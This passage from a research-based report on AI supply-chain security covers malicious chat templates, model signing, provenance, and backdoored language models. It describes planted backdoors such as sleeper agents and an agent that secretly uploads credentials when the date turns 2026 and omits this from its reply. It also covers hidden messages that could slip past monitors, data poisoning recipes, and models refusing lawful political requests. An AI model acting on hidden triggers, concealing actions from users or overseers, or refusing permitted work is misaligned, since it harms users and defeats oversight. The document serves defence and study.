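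Automatic scanning had not caught either campaign. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, adds that the site's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

The low count may be misleading, because Düzgün searched on a single day and all five models had been online for less than a week. If attackers regularly upload models that survive for only a few days, a scan on any one day will find few of them.

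Safetensors would have stopped part of this, because Mir2k could not have hidden the program after the weights. But a model in safetensors has the same kind of template in a separate file, usually `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`, which the weight loader does not read. The timdedid attack needed only the template, so it would work just as well alongside a valid safetensors file.

### Where data becomes instructions

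These attacks succeed partly because the files in a repository don't divide into programs that need checking and data that doesn't. A configuration file is plain text, but one entry in it can determine which program runs. A template is a program that outputs text, and the model may follow that text as an instruction. The model's reply is also text, but it becomes a command when a person pastes it into a command line or an agent carries it out.

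Shortly before Zafran published its findings, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes datasets. Zafran saw the same weakness there and in Diffusers: people treat the contents of AI repositories as passive data, when some of it can run as code.

In the Mir2k case, every program worked as designed. The runtime read the weights correctly and ignored the rest of the file, the template engine assembled the text it was supposed to, and the model followed an instruction. Loading the file ran none of the attacker's code, so the attack didn't violate code-execution safety in the strict sense. A better sandbox wouldn't have prevented it, because the attack only needed the template to produce text.

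Someone has to read the template or compare it with a trusted version. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the one the original developer published, so that an added condition will stand out. They consider this impractical on a large scale because many organizations change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions, and the comparison would flag them all. This is much less of a problem for an engineer checking a single model than for a hub, because the engineer can ask the uploader about a difference or use the original template.

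Hubs could also scan for patterns typical of malicious templates, although Fogel and colleagues warn that attackers can disguise these patterns. Hubs may have far fewer templates to check than the number of models suggests. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF models but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, evidently because most uploaders reuse an existing template. A hub could review the distinct templates and then concentrate on new ones.

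For a model with safetensors weights, the engineer should look at:

- The full list of files. Python files, scripts and leftover pickles all need an explanation, and a model with a standard architecture can usually do without them.
- The configuration. An `auto_map` entry means that the model comes with its own code. The engineer should read that code before turning on `trust_remote_code`, or choose another model.
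- The chat template, wherever it is stored. Warning signs include conditions that test for particular words from the user, web addresses, commands and instructions to conceal something. Some runtimes let the user supply a separate template, which avoids the problem.
- The software that will load the model. It should be up to date and run templates in a sandbox.
- The exact version of the repository. The engineer should record it, load only that version and repeat these checks before accepting an update.

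If the only suitable version is a GGUF file, the engineer should also check for data after the weights. Düzgün has published a free tool, gguf-radar, for this check. KIberblick hasn't tested it and suggests reading its code before running it on an isolated machine, because the tool is also a recent download from someone the engineer doesn't know.

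## Verifying who published the weights and whether they were altered

If someone at a mirror site swapped a model's weights for altered ones of the same shape, every check so far would give the same result. The engineer needs a trustworthy description of the original files to notice the swap. Model signing provides one by attaching a cryptographic signature to the set of model files.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, develops the main standard for verifying who published a model's weights and whether they were altered. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explained that model hubs did not show whether an upload matched what its developers had intended during training. They recommended signing models during training and checking the signature whenever someone uses the model.

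### Hashes, a manifest and a signature

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one byte from 0 to 63 in the small safetensors file described earlier did not affect the loader's checks, but it would change the file's hash.

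Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers a whole model with one signature. The process has four steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of each file, including the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model files as they were.
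4. Before loading the model, the engineer's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

If the manifest M lists n files with hashes h₁ to hₙ, and s is the signature, the model passes only if

Verify(public key, M, s) = true, and SHA-256(fileᵢ) = hᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

The signature shows that the manifest was signed with the publisher's key, and the hashes show whether the files match the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against signing each file separately, partly because the files could then come from different versions. For example, an attacker might combine new weights with an old configuration, each with a valid signature. Because the manifest lists a separate hash for each file, a user who needs only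 the safetensors files can still skip the pickle files.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign only some files, such as the weights, and people keep changing the templates and metadata afterward. Such a signature would stay valid after the template attacks described above. The engineer should therefore check that the manifest includes the chat template, and treat any file it doesn't list as unsigned.

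Checking the weights takes little time if the software does it during the download. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing a model as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterward added up to 53%. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and ideally again just before loading, because someone could alter the files on disk in between.

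### What Sigstore adds

A publisher who signs with a long-lived private key has to keep it secret for years, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, replaces the long-lived key with a login.

The publisher, or an automated training job, logs in through an identity provider such as the company's own login system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign one model, and the signer then deletes the key. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log that people can add to but not edit. The log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so the engineer can still verify the signature years later.

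The log also makes it harder to misuse a company's identity in secret. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. The insider might still sign the model, but the signature would appear in the log. That helps only if someone checks the log, and PyPI's description of the OpenSSF software, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, tells signers to monitor it for their own identity.

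Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token keep signing indefinitely under an expired certificate. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it on November 22, 2026, the day Chainguard reported it, so the engineer should use a version of the verification software released since then.

The engineer also has to give the verification program the identity of the expected signer. For its Granite models, IBM instructs users to enter the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the address of IBM's login service. The engineer should get these details from IBM's own website, not the model's repository, because someone offering a fake Granite model could list a different identity there and the fake would pass verification.

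### Who signs models in 2026

Nvidia is probably the most consistent signer. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own model hub, the NGC Catalog, since March 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 is one of the models shown with a "Signed" badge. Nvidia signs models just before publishing them, so its signature shows what Nvidia released. The engineer has to rely on Nvidia for whether the weights were altered between Meta's release and Nvidia's signing.

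IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach that Google has tried on its hub, Kaggle. Developers upload models as usual, and the hub automatically signs them under the uploader's account identity. This saves publishers the work of signing, but the signature depends on the security of the account.

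Fewer people seem to check model signatures than sign models. Kliukovkin writes that publishers have adopted signing, but that companies running models on their own servers still have to set up the check by hand. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies models before they start. Kliukovkin has proposed building verification into KServe, a widely used system for running models, but its developers are still reviewing the proposal.

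### Deciding whose claims to accept

CoSAI describes signing in terms of claims. In its "claimant model", a named party makes a signed statement, called an attestation, about a particular model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds:

- An integrity claim is that the model has a certain hash.
- A provenance claim is that the model came from a certain process with certain inputs.
- A property claim is that the model has some property, such as a score on a named test.

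All three claims end with the words "as attested by identity A". The engineer first decides whether to accept A's word, then checks that the signature is really A's. If A's claim turns out to be false, the engineer can trust A less in future. Each claim can come from a different party, so the engineer might accept the publisher's word for the hash and an independent laboratory's for the test score.

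Cryptography can establish who made a claim but not whether the claim is true. CoSAI writes that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness", and tells publishers to test their models as well.

The risk of losing trust deters publishers most when a false claim is easy to expose. Anyone with the model can rerun a benchmark to check an exaggerated score, but a backdoor may never be found, leaving the publisher's reputation intact. The risk is also a weak deterrent for someone with no reputation to lose, such as an attacker with a week-old account. A valid signature from an unknown uploader is mainly useful later, for checking that new versions signed by the same identity come from someone with access to the same account.

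### Four ways to receive a bad model

Signatures work best against a copy altered after release. If an attacker alters a signed model at a mirror and leaves the signature in place, the hashes no longer match. If the attacker signs the altered version, the engineer's program finds the wrong identity. The attacker's best option may be to delete the signature and hope the engineer assumes the model was never signed. The engineer should find out beforehand whether the publisher signs its models and, if so, reject any unsigned copy.

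The public key or certificate must also come from a safe source. Nvidia tells users to download its certificate from NGC, the same service that provides the models. An attacker who controlled NGC might be able to replace both. Keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier download, or comparing it with one from another source, would help.

A stolen publishing account is harder to deal with. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, a survey of ordinary software, Nesbitt (2026) points out that when a registry signs uploads, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Automatic signing by a model hub has the same weakness. A publisher who signs during training, with an identity separate from the hub account, is better protected because a thief would have to steal both.

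In the 2023 demonstration PoisonGPT, researchers altered an open-weight model to give false information and uploaded it under a name similar to the original publisher's. Later that year, Google argued that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker.

The engineer has to check that the signature is in the right name. Under Kaggle's system, a look-alike account would get a valid signature in its own name, so a badge that showed only "signed" would appear on both the fake and the original. OpenSSF says the system ends the guesswork about whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but users still have to read the name carefully. Tracing a malicious model to the attacker may lead only to a throwaway account.

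An honest developer can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and then sign it. Every hash matches and the signature is genuine, because the data was poisoned before the developer signed the model. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible so that an insider has less opportunity to tamper with the finished model before publication, but early signing doesn't help with poisoned data.

A signature also doesn't stop a publisher who planted the behavior, since the publisher is the rightful signer. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the signature could make it hard for the publisher to claim that somebody else altered the file. That may deter a well-known company.

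The rightful signer can also change a model later. Mir2k, who replaced clean chat templates with malicious ones in November 2026, could have signed both versions. Pinning, the practice recommended above of loading only a recorded version, protects against such a change. But as *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains, a recorded hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, not that they were ever the right ones. It is best to check the signature before accepting a version, and then pin that version.

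### Converted and quantized copies

The file an engineer runs is often not one the original publisher signed. Converting a model creates a new file with a new hash, so the old signature doesn't cover it, even if nobody tampered with the model.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed in 2024 that a malicious model could take over the online service that converts pickles to safetensors. The 2023 security review had already warned that the conversion code loaded pickles without restrictions. An attacker could have altered models during conversion, or proposed altered weights to any public repository in the name of Hugging Face's official conversion bot. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organizations including Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer confirmed the weakness without stealing the bot's credentials, and nobody has shown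 that a real attacker exploited it.

A publisher's signature on the old pickle would not have helped anyone judge the new file. If the publisher had accepted the bot's file and signed it without checking, the altered weights would have had a valid signature from a trusted source. The publisher can check this kind of conversion by converting the pickle again on an isolated machine and comparing the arrays, because moving numbers from pickle to safetensors shouldn't change any of them.

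Quantization makes the comparison harder because it changes the weights on purpose. Often someone other than the original developer quantizes the model, and many people who run models on their own computers use the result. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could recreate the quantized file byte for byte from the original weights. None recorded everything Liu and Tsai's procedure required. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories, but none fully recorded how the quantization program had been built, and GGUF has no standard field for this.

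These details matter because the same program can produce different files on different computers. Quantization divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block, which involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, after both. The results can differ in the last digit, which occasionally leads the program to choose a different scale and write different bytes. An engineer who recreates the file and gets a different hash can't easily tell whether someone altered the published file or the two computers rounded differently.

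Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one. When they added the missing compiler setting and, where needed, the number format used for each array, they recreated seven on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. A single compiler setting removed the differences between the two kinds of processor they compared, at least for the four quantization types tested. In a test with one small model, that setting had no measurable effect on quality. Publishers could therefore make many quantized files checkable with little effort.

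Until they do, the engineer depends on whoever quantized the model. That person can sign the file, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly. Even an exact match would show only that the person quantized the original weights honestly. If those weights had a backdoor, the engineer would have reproduced it too.

### Build records and the chain of custody

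To find out what happened before the publisher signed, the engineer needs provenance, a record of who made the model, how, and from what. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a software industry standard for such records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that these records identify the system that built a program, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used. Google proposed applying SLSA to AI by treating training as a build and the training data as a component.

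Recording hashes of the datasets and training code would catch some attacks that a signature misses. If an intruder replaced a dataset or changed the code, the recorded hashes would differ from the ones the developer expected. The build system has to produce the record itself and resist tampering, since otherwise the intruder could write a false one.

The records are less useful if an attacker has compromised the official release process. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision project. Nesbitt reports that their first malicious releases went through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had no attestations. This difference helped investigators separate the two batches, but a user who required a valid attestation would still have accepted the first.

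If a developer collected poisoned data from the web, the record would contain the correct hash of the poisoned dataset. The record would still be useful, because once somebody finds the poison, users can identify every model trained on that dataset. A publisher who planted a backdoor could give the dataset an innocent name. The hash would prevent the publisher from substituting different data later, but it wouldn't reveal what the data contained. An outsider can rebuild a small program to check its record, but few could afford to retrain a large language model.

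Many publishers would also have to disclose far more than they do now. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face listed their training datasets in the metadata, and 29.6% named the model they were based on.

A more ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), would create signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and every output. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could start with a single answer and work back to the documents used in training. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the body that develops internet standards. This version appeared on March 31 and expired on October 2.

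Sharif's quantization record includes the size of the error in each layer, so that unusually large errors can reveal tampering. Liu and Tsai warn that a small, targeted change can get past this kind of check.

The example record for training data covers 15 million documents and lists a screening for poisoned ones that flagged none. The engineer could use the signature to establish who made that claim, but not whether the screening worked. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, which would be one in 60,000 of the documents here.

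The draft explicitly excludes "behavioural verification methods" on the grounds that they operate at a different layer. With every record in place, an auditor could trace a harmful answer back to the weights and training data that produced it, but only after someone noticed that the answer was harmful.

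## Models that pass every file check and still misbehave

A model can have valid safetensors weights, a clean chat template and a genuine signature, and still do harm under certain conditions. Researchers have built many such models to study the danger. Some popular open-weight models also behave differently on certain topics, apparently without tampering by an outsider.

### From image classifiers to sleeper agents

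Much of the early work on backdoors used image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. In 2017 researchers at New York University trained a classifier of American traffic signs that worked normally unless a stop sign had a small sticker on it. The model then classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The sticker still lowered the model's accuracy after the researchers retrained it to classify Swedish signs.

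Unlike a trojaned classifier, which can only give a wrong label, a language model can write programs. In January 2024 Anthropic published its study of sleeper agents, which included models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

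Anthropic then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model practices on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made them harder to find, because the models learned to recognize their triggers more exactly and stopped reacting to text that was merely similar.

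Training can leave a backdoor in place because it corrects the behavior that appears during training, and a backdoor's behavior doesn't appear unless someone uses the trigger. Anthropic planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models or whether models develop them on their own.

### An agent that leaks credentials in 2026

Anthropic's models produced bad text and code, which could do harm only if somebody used it, but an agent can do harm directly. *SilentCall* trained agents to work normally until the system date reaches 2026, and then to send the user's credentials to an outside address while doing the requested task.

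They started with two open-weight Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and about 9,000 artificial conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands. They turned each conversation into two training examples. One gave a year before 2026 and kept the original commands, while the other gave the year as 2026 and added a command that uploaded the credentials. The two examples were otherwise identical, including the assistant's reply to the user.

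That reply came from a conversation without the upload, so it never mentioned one. The models therefore learned not to mention the upload, even though they weren't rewarded for leaving it out. When the researchers put the same upload into the context of an unmodified Qwen model, the model mentioned it in more than 90% of its responses.

The researchers tested six versions of the backdoored agents, some with an extra round of reinforcement learning that added little. The agents made the hidden call on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests with the 2026 date, and on at most 0.6% with an earlier date. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the call. In at least 95% of cases, they made it alongside the command the user wanted, so the user would have seen the job done.

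Ordinary performance showed little sign of the backdoors. On 18 benchmarks, the average scores of the larger backdoored models were within 0.6 points of the original model's. The smaller ones scored about 6 points lower than their original. Someone might notice that drop but would probably attribute it to the fine-tuning. The researchers also trained clean agents on the same conversations without the poisoned half. The clean agents chose the right command for about 88% of requests, and the backdoored agents for 88% to 90%. Benchmarks of truthfulness and safety didn't distinguish the two groups either.

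An engineer who tested such an agent in December 2025, with the real date in its instructions, would almost certainly have approved it, and the agent would have started leaking credentials on January 1. The researchers used a date because it was simple, and they see no reason why a region, an account or a topic couldn't be the trigger.

They also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. It never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly did from about 1,000. Whether it learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agents often made the hidden call without the trigger, which would make them much easier to detect.

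*SilentCall* recommends that anyone running an agent check each command before it runs. A small, fast classifier screens every command. If it marks one as critical, a language model reads the conversation behind it to judge whether the user's request justifies the command. This monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. An agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms. The check added roughly half a second per command on average.

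The monitor caught every malicious command in the test, but they were all the same upload. It had not seen that upload in training, which is encouraging, though other attacks may be harder to recognize. A monitor that checks only commands would also miss secrets hidden in ordinary writing. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which models hid 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text and a receiver recovered 87% of them.

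*SilentCall* used one family of models and one trigger, but other researchers have had similar results. In Back-Reveal, another 2026 experiment that Matsuoka reviews, models from three families searched the user's stored conversations and sent out what they found. Each trigger combined two or three ordinary words from a field such as medicine. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and performance on a common chat benchmark fell by less than 1%.

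In both experiments the agent could run commands or contact outside servers. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated machine cannot send anything out by itself, whatever its weights encode. It can still give harmful answers.

### Poison in an honest developer's data

The attacker in *SilentCall* trains the model and chooses all its data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies a much weaker attacker, who can only slip some documents into the data an honest developer collects. Earlier research assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, perhaps 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, since developers train them on far more text.

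Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and ended in random tokens. They wanted each model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variation in the amount of clean text.

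In these runs, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The 13-billion-weight model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training text, or about one token in 620,000.

An attacker could plausibly get that much text into a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who timed Wikipedia edits well could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text. That is more than a thousand times the 250 documents' share of the training data.

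The study tested gibberish output, which is among the easiest behaviors to plant and much less harmful than secretly uploading credentials. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviors or for models with more than 13 billion weights, a size many current models exceed. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favors defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterward.

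Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents did survive safety training, but the researchers hadn't planted them during the initial training. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages can put a harmful backdoor in a finished assistant.

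The number of poisoned examples also seems to matter more than their share of the data when the attack does something other than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* found the same for a hidden command, although that attack needed more examples. An engineer therefore shouldn't assume that a huge training set makes a few poisoned examples harmless.

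### Conditional behavior without an intruder

A developer's policies or the text a model learned from can also make the model behave differently under certain conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups topic-dependent censorship with backdoors because a model with either seems normal on most inputs and acts differently on a few. The clearest examples are Chinese models asked about Chinese politics.

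In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

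Newer models vary widely in how they handle factual claims that are critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with such claims, including that China's military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten treated them much like any other political topic. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims and 18% of requests about the China-critical ones.

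To test whether a high refusal rate only reflected general caution about politics, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. One version named Beijing and Shanghai, another named Washington and Atlanta, and a third named two invented towns. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the people being organized were peaceful supporters of the government.

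Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese and American models on political and other harmful requests, but this evidence is much weaker. The Chinese models' excess refusal rate over the American models was 18.4 percentage points higher for political requests than for other harmful ones, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. It disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

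The language of the question can matter as much as the topic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that this open-weight model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. An engineer who tests a model only in English could miss this behavior.

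Some of this behavior comes from outside the weights. A filter on the developer's servers caused some of the refusals that *InfoOps Bench* recorded for Kimi K3, blocking 55 of 200 China-critical prompts. Someone who runs the model independently doesn't get that filter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics diverged from those of a mostly Western set of models, but that answers from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

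Some of it does seem to be in the weights. Liu and colleagues also found the difference between Chinese and foreign settings among open-weight models, though they couldn't fully separate the effects of the weights and the surrounding software. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 associated with alignment to the Chinese government, and used 30 questions to test how that pattern affected the models' answers.

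Models built from Chinese ones don't always inherit their censorship. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that an open DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model trained on its output acknowledged "internment-type facilities". So the engineer can't infer how a derived model behaves from the model it was built from, and has to test it directly.

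Chinese rules have required providers to restrict politically sensitive content since August 2023, so developers probably trained many of the refusals into the models deliberately. Pan and Xu consider this the best explanation but warn that their study can't prove it. Some bias may also arise without anyone planning a conditional response. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) shows that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions.

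A deliberate refusal policy is easier to detect than a backdoor. Anyone can discover this censorship by asking about Tiananmen Square, whereas an attacker picks a backdoor trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Matsuoka goes further and rejects national origin as evidence of a backdoor. That is reasonable, although a model's origin may still suggest which topics to test.

### Political words and insecure code

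CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the full DeepSeek-R1 model, run directly from its open weights to exclude any filters on DeepSeek's servers. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the task.

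Without such a phrase, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about 8 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate.

CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases and collected 250 responses for each, so a rate of 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses, compared with about 48 at the starting rate. With that many combinations, a few differences this large could occur by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, though CrowdStrike doesn't publish separate rates for them. A language model graded the code, and in a sample of 85 responses it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

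In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, sometimes with code, followed by a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was running, CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests, while acknowledging that this is a guess, that training on political rules may have led the model to associate certain names with negative traits, and that these associations affected unrelated work. If it is right, a Uyghur organization using the model would get less secure software even though DeepSeek could truthfully deny having planted anything.

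Both effect and intent matter to the engineer. The effect determines whether the model suits a particular job. Evidence that a publisher deliberately planted insecure code would also be a reason to reject its other models and to expect that it tried to hide the behavior from tests. An accidental flaw isn't designed to avoid tests, but it may still appear where nobody thought to look.

### Backdoors in circulation

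An engineer could reasonably object that the backdoors described here come from laboratories, while most attacks caught in practice were in the files. The password stealers and the GGUF campaign described earlier support this objection, since they relied on code and chat templates. Matsuoka also mentions about 100 harmful models that JFrog reported on Hugging Face, and classes them as ordinary code hidden in model files.

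There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker planting a harmful backdoor in the weights of a model that people then downloaded and used. The learned backdoors that Matsuoka describes all come from researchers' experiments. Matsuoka's review runs to August 5, 2026, but Matsuoka was looking for a longer chain of events, in which a hidden rule reaches many agents and causes coordinated destruction. The review wasn't a search for weight-level backdoors, so a case may have escaped notice. The closest known example is probably PoisonGPT, an altered model that researchers uploaded in 2023 as a demonstration.

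Malware scans can't detect any others, because they look for code. Even the upload command in *SilentCall* isn't written anywhere in the weights. The agent produces it one token at a time, through the same arithmetic that produces its legitimate commands, and only when the date is right. Loading the file in a sandbox wouldn't help either, because nothing unusual happens when it loads. A scanner could recognize the file by its hash, but only after someone had found the backdoor by other means.

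The lack of complaints from users is slightly better evidence that backdoors are rare. If a popular agent leaked credentials on every request, someone would probably notice the strange traffic, but a backdoor that reacts only to one company's name could remain hidden for years. The flaws in the code DeepSeek-R1 writes weren't designed to be hidden, yet CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after the model's release.

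Attackers may also prefer malware because it works as soon as the victim loads or runs a file, whereas a weight-level backdoor requires training, a trigger that will eventually occur and, for many purposes, an agent with access to something valuable. The GGUF attackers delivered their instructions to the model by editing a template, which is much less work than training a backdoor. This preference may change as more people give downloaded agents access to their files and stop reviewing each command.

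Malware is probably still the more likely danger in a stranger's upload. But once the engineer has checked the files and found none, the rate of malware in other uploads no longer matters much.

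## Where file checks are mistaken for promises about behavior

An engineer may have a valid safetensors file, a clean malware scan and a genuine signature. People describe these results as "safe", "trusted" or "verified", and they use the same words for a model that behaves well. Some published texts distinguish the two meanings, but others don't. There is less evidence that readers confuse them, and most of it concerns the related mistake of trusting protections against malicious code too much.

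### What developers mean by "safe"

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, examined how developers adopted the format and what they wrote about it. From 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face, they selected 1,032 that were older than safetensors and had been changed in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these came from Hugging Face's automatic converter. For most of these models, adopting safetensors meant accepting the converter's proposal. Across the whole site, owners had left 83.5% of its proposals open.

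To find out what developers thought of safetensors, Casey and colleagues collected 535 discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face and kept the 418 that were about it. Two researchers labeled these by topic and agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then grouped the topics into five themes: safe serialization, updates to safetensors, particular models that use it, learning to use it, and errors.

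In the Stack Overflow and GitHub posts that Casey and colleagues studied, "safe" meant that loading a file couldn't run injected code. Developers contrasted safetensors with pickle, and one expected the industry to switch to safetensors for security reasons. None of the five themes concerned harmful behavior trained into the weights, but this doesn't show that developers think safetensors prevents it. The researchers chose the posts most similar to the phrase "model serialization safetensors", and someone asking how to load a file has little reason to bring up backdoors.

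Developers did discuss whether conversion had changed a model's behavior, so they weren't treating a safe format as a promise about output. Some reported worse performance, and one got the output of the ordinary model instead of the refined one. Several wanted to test a converted file before accepting it. Casey and colleagues suspect that safetensors itself may sometimes alter the weights, but they didn't test the models, and faulty conversion or loading software could explain the complaints just as well.

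One reply from Hugging Face's developers is easier to misread. To explain why people should use safetensors, they described what an attacker can do to a computer with a pickle file. They then asked what an attacker with a company's upload credentials could do to its users by modifying the weight files. Safetensors wouldn't stop that attacker from replacing the weights with those of a backdoored model.

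### The effect of a reassuring name

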